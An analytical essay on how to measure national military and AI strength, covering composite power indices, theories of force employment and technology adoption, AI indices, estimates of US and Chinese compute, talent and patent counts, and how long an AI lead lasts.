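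A common score for such a forecast is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better. If B wins, a forecast that gave B a 10% chance scores 2.3, while one that gave B a 50% chance scores 0.7. Comparing the average score over many disputes with that of a forecast based only on how often each outcome occurs shows how much an indicator helps.

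Carroll and Kenkel then looked for a better measure in the same data. They trained machine-learning models on each side's six components, without averaging them, to find which combinations were associated with victory. They combined several kinds of model and tested the forecasts on disputes left out of the training, because a flexible model can memorise the outcomes it was trained on. The resulting probabilities are the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score.

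"Prediction, Proxies, and Power" found the capability ratio "barely better than random guessing" at predicting dispute outcomes, and its own score better by an order of magnitude. A tenfold improvement on so weak a baseline can still leave most of the error. If the ratio removed 2% of the average penalty for random guessing, for example, a measure ten times as good would remove 20% and leave 80%.

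Still, both measures draw on the same six figures, so averaging must throw away useful information. A fixed average counts a tonne of steel the same in 1850 and 2000. It also can't reflect that a large army may be of little use without the industry to equip it. Carroll and Kenkel also substituted their score for the standard measure in 18 earlier studies that had used it as a control. In most of them, the model then fitted both the original data and data held back for testing better. In one further replication, the change reversed the original conclusion about when states fight.

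*The Balance of Power and War* gives less weight to the choice of measure because the usual measures of power correlate strongly with one another. Both findings can be right. Any sensible measure ranks the United States above Luxembourg, and thousands of such pairs raise the correlation. The measures differ on pairs that are closer in strength, which are the pairs an assessor worries about.

The chapter's evidence on research design is more worrying. It uses CINC to test whether the balance of power affects who starts a confrontation. When each country in a pair is a separate observation, stronger countries are more likely to start one. When each pair is one observation, pairs with a large imbalance are less likely to fight at all. The chapter presents this as an unexplained contradiction, but both results may be true, since a stronger state could start most of the fights in an unequal pair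 even if such pairs rarely fight. Still, the two results would support opposite policies if quoted separately. In both analyses, the power ratio makes almost no practical difference to the chance of a confrontation.

#### The fights that never happened

The ratio has one good defence, the selection effect. A state that is obviously weaker will often give in before there is any dispute to record, so the recorded disputes disproportionately involve weaker states that had some reason for hope that the ratio doesn't measure.

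Suppose there are 100 quarrels between states. In 80 of them the sides are very unequal, and an indicator would predict the winner 95% of the time. In the other 20 they are closely matched, and it would be right 55% of the time. Over all 100 it would be right 87% of the time. But if the weaker side backs down in 75 of the unequal quarrels, only 25 disputes enter the record, and the indicator is right in about 16 of them, or 63%.

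So the ratio may be a better measure of strength than its record suggests. This helps little in assessing the United States and China, because their balance is one of the close cases and neither will back down on the basis of figures alone.

The hard test of DOE would be whether it predicts disputes that took place after its data ended. If it predicted those no better than the ratio, its earlier advantage would probably reflect patterns specific to the period its data covers. Nobody could build a similar score for AI today, because it would require records of how the two sides' AI differed in hundreds of disputes.

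### Gross and net resources

In "The Power of Nations" (2018), Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued that standard indicators such as gross domestic product (GDP), military spending and CINC exaggerate the strength of poor countries with large populations. These indicators add up a country's resources without subtracting what it costs to feed, police and protect its people. A state can use only the remainder, its net resources, against a rival.

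Nobody has good figures for those costs over two centuries, so Beckley used a rough proxy:

power = GDP × GDP per person

This measure multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which equals GDP squared divided by population. If two countries have equal GDPs and one has half as many people, the less populous country scores twice as high.

Nineteenth-century China is the clearest example. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that China's economy in 1870 was almost twice the size of Britain's. But he put output per person at about $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain, in 1990 prices, so Beckley's formula puts Britain ahead by more than three to one. Britain had already beaten China in two wars. Most of China's output went to feeding the farmers who produced it, and its army was also putting down rebellions at home.

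Beckley examined four long rivalries in which gross and net measures favoured different sides: Britain and China, Japan and China, Germany and Russia up to 1917, and the United States and the Soviet Union. These cases are well chosen, because a rivalry in which both measures favour the same side can't show which measure predicts better. In each, the side with more net resources came out ahead. Beckley also found that the formula predicted the outcomes of 200 years of great-power wars and disputes better than gross indicators did, and that it improved the fit of most of the recent studies Beckley reran with it.

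The formula fits the Second World War less well. On Maddison's figures for 1938, it puts Germany ahead of the Soviet Union by about two to one, yet Germany lost. The Soviet Union had powerful allies and Germany was also fighting on other fronts, but great-power wars often involve allies. Vietnam is also hard to reconcile with the formula. Kitchen argues that losing there did not make the United States less powerful than North Vietnam, because power is a capacity and its use can fail. That is a fair point about the meaning of "power", but it doesn't justify using the formula to forecast who achieves their aims.

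Squaring GDP also squares any error in it. Kitchen mentions that Nigeria's reported GDP rose by 89% in 2014 when the country revised its statistics. Under Beckley's formula, that revision would have raised Nigeria's measured power to about 3.6 times its previous level.

The comparison between the United States and China, which matters most here, has the same sensitivity. In 2024 the American economy was worth about $29 trillion and the Chinese economy about $19 trillion, with populations of about 340 million and 1.4 billion. The formula gives the United States nearly ten times China's power. But prices are lower in China, and adjusting for them raises the value of its economy to about $38 trillion and cuts the American lead to about 2.4 to one. The Lowy Institute's *Economic capability 2035* (2026) applies the formula to price-adjusted forecasts and gives the result 0.83% of the total weight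 in its index. That low weight seems sensible given this sensitivity.

Beckley's idea is more useful for AI than the formula. A country's gross compute includes the chips that run shopping sites and chatbots. Its net compute for military purposes is what it could spare in a war, which is much harder to find.

### How much depends on the way forces fight

All these measures leave out force employment, which Marshall thought had decided the battle for France in 1940. Stephen Biddle made it the centre of a theory in *Military Power* (2004), where he argued that since about 1918, firepower has been so lethal that an army can survive only by using what he called the modern system. In this system, soldiers disperse, use cover, move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy, and combine infantry, artillery and tanks. Defenders also arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves.

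According to Biddle, technology and numbers matter, but how much they matter depends on whether an army fights in this way. Suppose that new guns and sensors raise losses per 100 soldiers from 20 to 60 in an exposed unit, but only from 5 to 8 in a dispersed, hidden one. A historian who looked only at battles against exposed units would conclude that the technology had changed war completely.

Biddle tested this with battles for which the theories gave different forecasts. In March 1918, the German army attacked the British in northern France with almost no tanks and no great overall superiority in numbers. Judged on material alone, the attack should have stalled like most earlier offensives, but it broke through because the assault troops used the new methods and many of the British defenders were too far forward. In July 1944, in Operation Goodwood, three British armoured divisions attacked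 near Caen after an enormous air bombardment. They had every material advantage, but they met a deep German defence with reserves behind it, gained a few miles and lost several hundred tanks. Biddle's third case was the 1991 Gulf War. He supplemented the cases with statistical tests and computer simulations of battles.

Three battles are too few to show how often the theory holds, but these are well chosen because an explanation based on material strength predicts the wrong outcome in the first two. The theory would be doubtful if a dispersed, well-hidden defender lost as badly to a new weapon as a careless one did.

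Lawrence Freedman, a British historian of strategy, asked in a 2005 review whether Biddle had a theory of war or only of battle. An army can win most of its battles and still lose the war because its government runs out of money, allies or patience. Judging skill after a battle also risks circular reasoning, because it is easy to decide that the winner fought more skilfully. To avoid this, an analyst has to judge skill beforehand from exercises, manuals and training hours. That is hard to do from outside, which may partly explain why such predictions have, as Biddle concedes, a poor record.

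AI could undermine the theory in another way. The modern system depends on soldiers under cover being hard to find. If thousands of cheap drones can search every tree line and recognise a person in the shadows, dispersal and cover will protect soldiers much less. Biddle argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2023 that the war in Ukraine looked more like an evolution of earlier wars than a revolution, with heavy losses for exposed attackers and slow progress against deep defences. For a century, armies have kept finding new ways to hide. However, most drones in 2023 had human pilots, who could each search only one tree line at a time.

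### From invention to military power

If so much depends on how armies use technology, an assessor should also ask which armies learn to use it. Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains this by adoption capacity, which is partly financial and partly organisational. The organisational part covers how much a military must change its training, careers and habits to use the innovation, and how willing it is to experiment.

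Horowitz studied aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons, the battle fleets of the early twentieth century and suicide bombing. Carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, so very few navies have mastered them. Suicide bombing is cheap but requires a group to recruit, train and plan differently. It spread among newer groups, while older ones with settled methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it.

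Carriers also show how an inventor can lose its lead. Britain completed the first one with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but for most of the next two decades the air force rather than the navy controlled its aircraft, and the United States and Japan overtook Britain. An essay from CSET, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, credits the later American victory over Japan to better ways of organising and operating carriers. That is doubtful, because Japan was the first to mass six carriers in one striking force. The United States also later built far more carriers than Japan could build to replace its losses, so shipbuilding capacity explains the victory at least as well.

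The essay applies the "revolution in military affairs", a framework from Marshall's office in which new technology transforms war only when new operating concepts and usually new organisations come with it. According to the essay, neither the United States nor China had yet changed its military organisation because of AI. This is now slightly out of date, because in December 2025 the US Army created a career track for officers who specialise in AI.

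Horowitz's theory would be weakened if a rich but rigid military quickly mastered a demanding innovation, or if a flexible and well-funded one repeatedly failed. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz expected commercial technology to spread fast and give the first military to use it only a brief advantage, while systems built only for war might give a longer one. Software that is cheap but requires large changes in habits resembles Horowitz's case of suicide bombing. If the parallel holds, small or new forces could benefit before the great powers do.

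#### Electricity and other general-purpose technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies the same question for whole economies. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the rise of great powers depends more on how widely they spread a general-purpose technology than on whether they dominate new industries. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries can use and keep improving. Many historians have instead emphasized dominance of new industries, such as cotton in Britain.

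Ding compares three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain gained its advantage by spreading iron machinery across many trades. In the second, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States overtook Britain because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts more widely than any other country's. In the third, Japan led in consumer electronics and, for a time, in memory chips. Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States, but it didn't, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy. In each case, a large supply of ordinary engineers and mechanics who could adapt the technology to local uses helped more than a few brilliant inventors did.

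The Japanese case is valuable because Japan failed to become the leading economy, and a study of only the countries that rose would not show whether others had done the same things without rising. It would count against Ding's theory if a country had become the leading economy by dominating one new industry while the general technology spread slowly through the rest of its economy. But there are only three industrial revolutions to check, and deciding which technology was the important one in each takes judgement.

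The outcome Ding studies is also productivity over decades, not military victory. Ding and Allan Dafoe connected it to military power in "Engines of power" (2023), using electricity as their main case. They expect a general-purpose technology to affect armed forces broadly, after a delay, and often indirectly, by making the civilian economy more productive. Electricity powered radios, searchlights, gun controls, the motors of submerged submarines, and the factories that made other equipment, but it did not produce a single decisive weapon. Militaries backed by a strong electrical industry gained the most.

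In the United States, electric motors did not supply half of the power in factories until about 1920, some 40 years after the first power stations. The delay came largely from the need to reorganise factories. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and left everything else alone. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, suggest that AI may be at a stage similar to when owners had replaced only the engine.

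If one country gained a quick and lasting military edge from a narrow use of AI, despite a weak civilian industry, that would be evidence against Ding and Dafoe's argument. Electricity is also only one case, and it spread slowly. AI may spread faster because, unlike a power station, which cannot design a better one, it already writes software, including software that could help organisations adopt it.

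#### What becomes scarce when prediction is cheap

Economists expect that when something becomes cheaper, the things people use with it become more valuable. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) applies this to war, treating AI as a cheaper way to make statistical predictions, such as whether a shape in an image is a tank. As these predictions get cheaper, it becomes more important for a military to have good data to make them and people to judge how to act on them.

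This leads to four kinds of task, shown here with invented examples:

| | The goal is clear | People disagree about the goal, or it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good data | Automate: forecast when a truck's engine will fail | People and machines together: choose targets from clear images of a town |
| Poor data | Automation is premature: identify camouflaged launchers from a few photographs | Leave it to people: decide whether an enemy is bluffing |

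The argument implies that a rival with excellent models may gain little if its data are poor or its commanders disagree about their aims. It also implies that opponents will attack the data and try to confuse the commanders, and the PLA's counter-AI training prepares its troops to do both.

Goldfarb and Lindsay reason from economic theory and illustrate it with military tasks, so they offer no test of the kind that Carroll and Kenkel ran. It would count against their argument if a force that cut its trained staff and kept mediocre data still outperformed a similar force with better staff and data. They also wrote when most military AI classified images or forecast breakdowns, whereas Pruet and colleagues are concerned with systems that plan, reason and coordinate. If those systems can gather their own data and handle part of the judgement, people may be scarce in fewer places than the table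 suggests, though they would probably remain scarce longest in deciding what a war is for.

### When ideas spread in months

An assessor who accepts Ding's argument will give less weight to invention, and several recent writers would give it even less. In a 2026 essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer argues that AI has unusual "idea fluidity," meaning new methods cross borders too quickly for any country to keep the benefit of discovering them.

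Dotterrer contrasts this with nuclear weapons. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for generations, but only ten countries have ever built a bomb, because enriched uranium is hard to get. In AI, companies and universities have published many of the central methods, and anyone can buy at least some of the chips. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, hobbyists and researchers produced improved versions within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined techniques from Western research and rivalled the best American systems. Dotterrer estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading models by about three months.

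The three-month figure compares released models, so it may miss stronger ones that companies use privately before release. Companies and governments can also stop publishing openly. A military model trained on secret sonar recordings doesn't spread through journals, though someone may steal it.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the speed of progress. *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027*, two widely read essays cited by Pruet and colleagues, explore how even a small lead could become decisive if AI progress is fast enough. If AI sped up some field of military research tenfold, a three-month lead would be worth two and a half years of research at the old pace.

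Such a lead matters only if the leader can field the results before the rival fields its own copy. Suppose country A makes a breakthrough and takes 24 months to get it to its units. Country B copies it after three months and needs 12 more to field it, so B has the capability nine months before A. A would have to field it in less than 15 months to benefit from being first.

This is why Dotterrer and several officials whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed treat adoption as decisive. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Dotterrer cites the analyst Shannon Vaughn, who regards China's military AI effort as a contest in adoption more than in technology. Dotterrer thinks China designed military-civil fusion for this contest, but it is much harder to observe how fast the policy is working than how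 it is designed.

The American evidence is more specific. The US Army sends some of its academically strongest officers to study AI, then promotes them less often than other officers. The programme takes about four years, during which they miss the postings that promotion boards look for. Dotterrer, who reports this, was in the first group and so has a personal interest, but the mechanism is easy to check, and an assessor using Horowitz's theory would look for it.

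Some input indicators remain useful even when ideas spread easily between countries. If every country has the same methods, differences in compute may matter more, because countries can run those methods at very different scales. Dotterrer accepts this and adds that the chips have to be where forces can use them. For example, a ship that has lost its satellite link can't use a model running in a data centre in Virginia.

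### Too few wars, and a faster technology

The Correlates of War project lists fewer than 100 wars between states from 1816 to 2007. Only a handful of wars since then have involved much AI, and none has been between two countries with advanced AI industries. Even 20 wars involving much AI would provide only limited evidence about what predicts victory. If an indicator picked the winner in 14 of them, coin flips would still do at least as well about one time in 17.

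This problem is worse for AI because there are so many candidate indicators, including chips, papers, patents, engineers, contracts and benchmark scores. If an analyst tested ten independent indicators with no predictive value on the same 20 wars, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them got 14 or more right. An analyst can avoid this by naming the indicator before looking at the outcomes.

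The older studies also assume that a country's standing changes slowly. A yearly figure is good enough for steel output that changes by a few per cent a year, but a yearly figure for AI could be out of date before anyone publishes it. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030. By 2040, navies would face sensors a century ahead of those of 2030, before the last of the planned American Columbia-class submarines had gone on its first deployment. This is a thought experiment from a company that sells AI, and building and testing sensors at sea would probably slow progress. But no past military innovation comes close to that pace, so the historical studies offer little guidance if something like it happens.

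Adoption may speed up too. About one person in ten was using large AI models by early 2026, little more than three years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas electricity took decades to reach a similar share of the world. But people can ask a chatbot questions without reorganising anything. A brigade that wants AI to plan its artillery fire has to change its radios, its staff and its rules about who may approve a strike, which is more like rearranging a factory to use electric power.

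Adoption also happens often enough to study. Armed forces introduce new software every month, whereas wars between major powers are rare, so an assessor can collect dozens of cases and record how long each took and whether the units kept using the software. The Pentagon now wants to integrate new commercial models within 30 days of their public release and to manage adoption rates as a decisive variable. Kitchen warns that officials who manage by an indicator tend to improve the indicator itself, as they did with body counts in Vietnam. A department could meet the 30-day target by installing each new model on computers where nobody uses it. To catch this, the assessor could pick some units at random each quarter and time the same job with and without the software.

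## Indices of national AI strength: compute, talent, research and models

There have been too few wars to show which indicators of AI strength matter, so most published comparisons use dozens at once. Analysts combine figures on each country's investment, patents, supercomputers and so on into one score, called a composite index. CINC is a composite index with six components. AI indices usually have many more, and people often quote them as if they ranked countries by power.

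### Choosing, rescaling, weighting and adding

Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool has scored 36 countries on vibrancy, defined as the level of activity, development and impact of AI in a country. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) explains the scoring method.

They began by choosing 42 indicators in eight groups, such as research, economy, infrastructure and public opinion. Each indicator needed figures for many countries in most years, which ruled out some of the most useful candidates. They considered the share of businesses that use AI, for example, but the surveys covered too few countries. The final list includes the number of AI degree courses taught in English and the number of times legislators mention AI, but nothing about armed forces.

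The next step puts patents, dollars and internet speeds on one scale. For each indicator, the tool gives the leading country 100 and the last country 0, and places the others in between:

score = 100 × (country's figure − lowest figure) / (highest figure − lowest figure)

Scaling scores from 0 for the lowest country to 100 for the highest makes every score depend on the leader. Stanford counted 40 notable AI models from the United States in 2024 and 15 from China, figures that *Quantifying the AI Gap* (Li and Yin, 2025) cites in building its own index. If the lowest country produced none, China scores 37.5. If the United States produced 60 models the next year and China produced 20, China's score would fall to 33 even though it had produced a third more models than before.

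Four senior members of the Stanford team each rated the indicators and groups by how relevant they seemed, and the tool uses the median rating as the weight. The four considered education and responsible AI fairly important but gave them less weight because the data covered some countries poorly. The weights therefore reflect how easy something is to measure as well as how much it matters. Users can change the weights with sliders on the website.

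Finally, the tool takes a weighted average within each group and then a weighted average of the groups. If a country's figure for an indicator is missing, the tool substitutes the median of all the countries. That is harmless for internet speed, but in a military index it would make a country look average whether it was hiding a strong programme or a weak one.

### How the weights pick the winner

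Suppose an index of military AI has four indicators. Country A has excellent resources but uses them poorly, while country B has less but uses it well.

| | Compute | Talent | Fielded systems | Doctrine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| Country B | 40 | 60 | 70 | 70 |

The same eight numbers can produce a tie or a win for either country:

| Method | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
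| Equal weights | 60 | 60 |
| 30% each for compute and talent, 20% each for the others | 65 | 58 |
| 20% each for compute and talent, 30% each for the others | 55 | 62 |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 54 | 59 |

If compute and talent have the same weight as each other, and so do fielded systems and doctrine, A ranks higher whenever the two inputs together make up more than half the total weight. The ranking then reflects little more than what its designer already believed about inputs.

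The geometric mean multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. Under an ordinary average, A's 90 for compute makes up for its 30 for fielded systems, even though spare chips in a data centre can't replace equipment that units never received. Multiplying limits this compensation, and a country that scores zero on any of the four scores zero overall. This is closer to how military AI works, since the shares in the earlier example of hunting missile launchers also multiplied.

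The geometric mean is the better formula, but it is most sensitive to the lowest scores. If A's true score for fielded systems were 40 instead of 30, its total would rise from 54 to 58, almost level with B. The same ten-point error in compute would add less than two points. This sensitivity is a drawback because outsiders usually know least about fielded systems.

### Three indices, three gaps

The current edition of Stanford's tool dates from November 2025 and covers 2024. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* lists the leading scores as 78.60 for the United States, 36.95 for China, 21.59 for India, 17.24 for South Korea and 16.64 for the United Kingdom. An update is planned by the end of 2026, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

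Scores from different editions of the same index are hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *Global AI Power Rankings* (2024) ranked the United Kingdom third for 2023. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool 2025* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2025) used a refined, shorter list of indicators and ranked the United Kingdom sixth for the same year. The revised figures show the country rising from sixth to fifth in a year, but comparing the headline ranks from the two editions would suggest a fall from third to fifth.

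The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, a state body, publishes a rival index with Peking University. It covers 46 countries with 41 indicators. 刘 (2026) reported the latest results in *《全球人工智能创新指数报告2026》发布*, an article for the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Li and Yin's index has seven weighted dimensions.

| Index | Period of the data | United States | China | Gap |
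| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford's Vibrancy Tool | 2024 | 78.60 | 36.95 | 41.65 |
| Chinese state institute | 2025 | 78.44 | 60.49 | 17.95 |
| Li and Yin | Mostly 2023 and 2024 | 68.1 | 59.4 | 8.7 |

All three put the United States first, but they differ on the size of its lead because a "point" doesn't measure any defined quantity. Li and Yin compare each figure with fixed upper and lower limits, such as international benchmarks or policy goals, so that a country's score doesn't fall just because the leader improves. This works better for tracking change, but someone still has to choose the limits.

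The published breakdown lets readers test the effect of the weights. The largest American leads are in industry and in policy and governance, while China leads in social impact, which includes mobile payments and industrial robots. Neither policy nor social impact has much to do with war. Dropping only policy and rescaling the remaining weights cuts the overall American lead from about 9 points to 6, while dropping only social impact raises it to 13.

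The Chinese institute's scores show the American lead shrinking by about two points a year, from 22.02 in 2023 to 17.95 in 2025. The institute has an obvious reason to show progress, since its index is official. But it also admits that China trails in high-performance compute, basic research and highly cited papers at the top conferences, and that the gap in venture capital has widened. Officials who want more money for chips might also have reasons to report these weaknesses.

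There appears to be no established public index of military AI. Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) reviews how existing AI indices choose, group and weight their indicators, but by design does not compare their scores. The five tools that Fattorini and colleagues compared in 2024 cover AI activity, public services, adoption, investment and policy. The closest to a military index is probably the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's Critical Technology Tracker, which covers fields such as drone swarms and put China first in 57 of 64 technologies in 2024. But it ranks countries by their share of highly cited papers, so a country could rank first in drone swarms without having any. A military index would need figures on the fielding and use of AI systems, which governments keep secret.

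For now, an assessor learns more from the separate indicators than from any total.

### Compute

Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a leading chip from 2022) that would do the same work. They have to estimate China's holdings from outside. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) does this for one of the largest Chinese sites, in Inner Mongolia.

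Cottier and Bye started with satellite images of the campus, which has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. The buildings in the northern zone have few cooling towers, so they probably don't contain many AI servers, which produce a lot of heat. Simply counting buildings would therefore have given a badly wrong estimate. Cottier and Bye used the number, type and size of the cooling units on the other four buildings to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. Water vapour above a tower and blurred colours where fans were turning showed which buildings were running. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips were available when each building opened, and converted these to H100-equivalents.

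The estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. If the Colossus figure were exact, the interval for Horinger would imply a ratio between about 8 and about 32. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's cost so far at $6.4 billion and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

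Comparisons of national compute give very different ratios, mostly because they count different things. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution says the United States has roughly seven times China's compute capacity, which counts chips already in place. Estimates of yearly output show a wider gap. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, a ratio of between 43 and 111 to one.

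If output is that lopsided, the American lead in installed chips should grow. Smuggling could slow that growth but probably not stop it. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, Huawei would still produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

American chip output looks overwhelming in peacetime, but it could be a misleading indicator in a war over Taiwan. Companies such as Nvidia design the chips in the United States, and factories in Taiwan make most of them. A blockade or invasion could stop the supply within days, and the existing stock of chips would then matter much more than yearly output.

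#### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese companies also use many chips that Huawei didn't make. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China, nearly nine times the power Horinger uses. At Horinger's ratio of compute to power, those chips would provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents, and more if most of them are recent.

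Renting compute abroad may matter even more. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote use of foreign data centres at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. For comparison, Cottier and Bye cite an estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, equal to about 690,000 H100s. Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) argues that Washington will eventually have to restrict cloud services in some way if it keeps trying to limit China's access to frontier AI.

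An assessor should count rented chips as Chinese when measuring China's capacity to train models in peacetime, since the company renting them can take the finished model home. They mostly shouldn't count toward its capacity to run AI during a war, because the owners could cut off access on the first day. Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources applies here again, and for China the difference could be very large. A similar problem arises on the American side. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

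None of these figures measures what armed forces have. Contracts give some evidence of the PLA's purchases of chips and models, but satellite images can't show whose workloads run on the chips at Horinger.

### Talent

Counts of AI researchers usually start from papers accepted at leading conferences. Analysts look up where each author earned a first degree, as a sign of which country trained them, and where they work now. The best-known count, by the American think tank MacroPolo, used papers from the NeurIPS conference. Among the top fifth of researchers in 2022, 47% earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. In 2019, 59% worked in the United States and 11% in China.

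These figures are old, but Wang writes that American labs still attract many Chinese researchers in 2026 with higher salaries, far more compute and talented colleagues. If that is right, talent and compute are not independent indicators. An index that adds them partly counts the American lead in chips twice, and a country that lost its lead in chips could also lose some of its researchers.

Counting AI researchers by where they work overstates how many the American military could call on. Many Chinese citizens at American companies couldn't easily get a security clearance, so the Pentagon can use them only indirectly, through the products they help to build, and some might go home in a crisis. Counting researchers by the country of their first degree overstates the number available to the PLA.

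The data on China are also limited. Several of Stanford's talent indicators come from LinkedIn, which closed its last service for mainland China in 2023. According to Outlook Business, Stanford warns that the data may understate the scale of Chinese AI.

A deeper problem with counting star researchers is that it leaves out ordinary engineers. Ding found that a large supply of them did more for the great powers than a few brilliant inventors did. An armed force probably needs people who can retrain a model at a forward base more than it needs conference speakers. Nobody publishes a figure for how many such people a force has, but an assessor could look for job codes, training places and promotion rates, such as those of the American officers who study AI.

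### Papers and patents

China often leads in research output, which is easy to count. It produced the most AI papers, citations and patents in 2024, according to Outlook Business, and Li and Yin put its share of the world's AI patents at 69.7%, based on 2023 figures. But the state institute in Beijing ranks China behind the United States in highly cited papers at top conferences. Both findings can be true, because a country can collect the most citations by publishing a very large number of moderately useful papers.

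Patent counts depend heavily on local filing habits. Chinese local governments paid for patents for years, which encouraged people to file them regardless of the invention's quality. Many American companies protect their AI methods as trade secrets instead of patenting them.

These indicators can even move in the opposite direction to military capability. Suppose a country has 100 good computer vision researchers who publish 200 papers a year, and it moves 40 of them into a secret programme for recognising ships. Its published output falls to about 120 papers, so an index would show a decline in the year that its navy gained the most. A rise in papers about a military subject is better evidence, particularly if the authors work at a military university, but it shows interest in a problem and may come years before anyone solves it. Marshall noticed with Soviet journals that what people publish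 can change independently of what they build.

### The gap between leading models

Analysts measure the gap between American and Chinese models in two main ways. They can compare the models' scores at one moment, or find the age of the newest American model that Chinese models can match.

The Next Web (2026) summarises Stanford's scores. In May 2023 the American lead on major benchmarks was between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points. In March 2026 the best American model scored 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard and the best Chinese one 1,464. Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same question, asks which is better, and turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. The Next Web calls this a lead of less than three percentage points, apparently because 39 is less than 3% of 1,464. That is a mistake, because only the difference between two chess-style scores has a meaning. Adding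 1,000 to every score would change the percentage and nothing else. On the usual chess formula, a difference of 39 gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

so users would prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time.

The American lead looks more substantial when measured in months. Writing in November 2026, Wang puts it at six to nine months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, at up to nine. Ahmed attributes China's lag to American export controls, the immaturity of China's own chips and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts Chinese models several months or more behind, with a clear American lead in long tasks that an AI agent carries out on its own.

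The gap may have grown between March and November, but the two measures can also show different gaps on the same day. Ordinary users ask many questions that both models answer well, while small differences in reliability matter more in long tasks. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first completes a 100-step task in about 37% of attempts and the second in about 13%.

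Neither kind of gap describes the AI that soldiers have, because the best model may never reach the units that need it. Public benchmarks also leave out most military tasks, such as recognising a particular radar from its signal, so a country that is six months behind in chatbots could be ahead in recognising radars.

### How long a lead lasts

Even a large lead in compute may only briefly delay a rival from gaining a particular capability. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. Some costs fell faster. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

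A rough calculation shows what this does to a lead. Suppose the leader has k times as much compute as its rival, both spend the same share of it on some capability, and the leader can only just afford it. The rival has to wait until the cost has fallen by a factor of k:

months of delay = 12 × ln(k) / ln(13)

| Leader's advantage in compute | Months until the rival can afford the same capability |
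| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3 |
| 7 times | 9 |
| 25 times | 15 |
| 100 times | 22 |

The sevenfold advantage that Wang describes translates to a wait of nine months, the top of Wang's own range for the lead in models. The match may be a coincidence, because the 13-fold figure is for the cost of using AI, and training costs may not fall at the same rate. Some of the saving comes from better chips, which export controls are meant to keep from China, so a Chinese company might wait longer than the table suggests. But it could also shorten the wait by spending a larger share of its compute on the one capability it wants most.

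Either way, nine months is less time than most armed forces need to put new software into service.

The calculation applies to tasks with a fixed standard, such as reliably recognising a type of missile launcher. Once both sides meet the standard, the leader gains little from meeting it more cheaply. In other tasks, such as finding flaws in each other's networks before the owner repairs them, the two sides compete directly. A 13-fold fall in cost lets both sides run 13 times as many copies, so the side with seven times the compute still runs seven times as many as its rival. Cheaper AI therefore removes the leader's advantage within months on fixed-standard tasks, but may leave it intact for years where the sides compete directly.

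Falling prices also make the indices outdated quickly. Stanford's current scores describe 2024, and if the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, it falls 169-fold in two years.

### Is compute the right thing to count?

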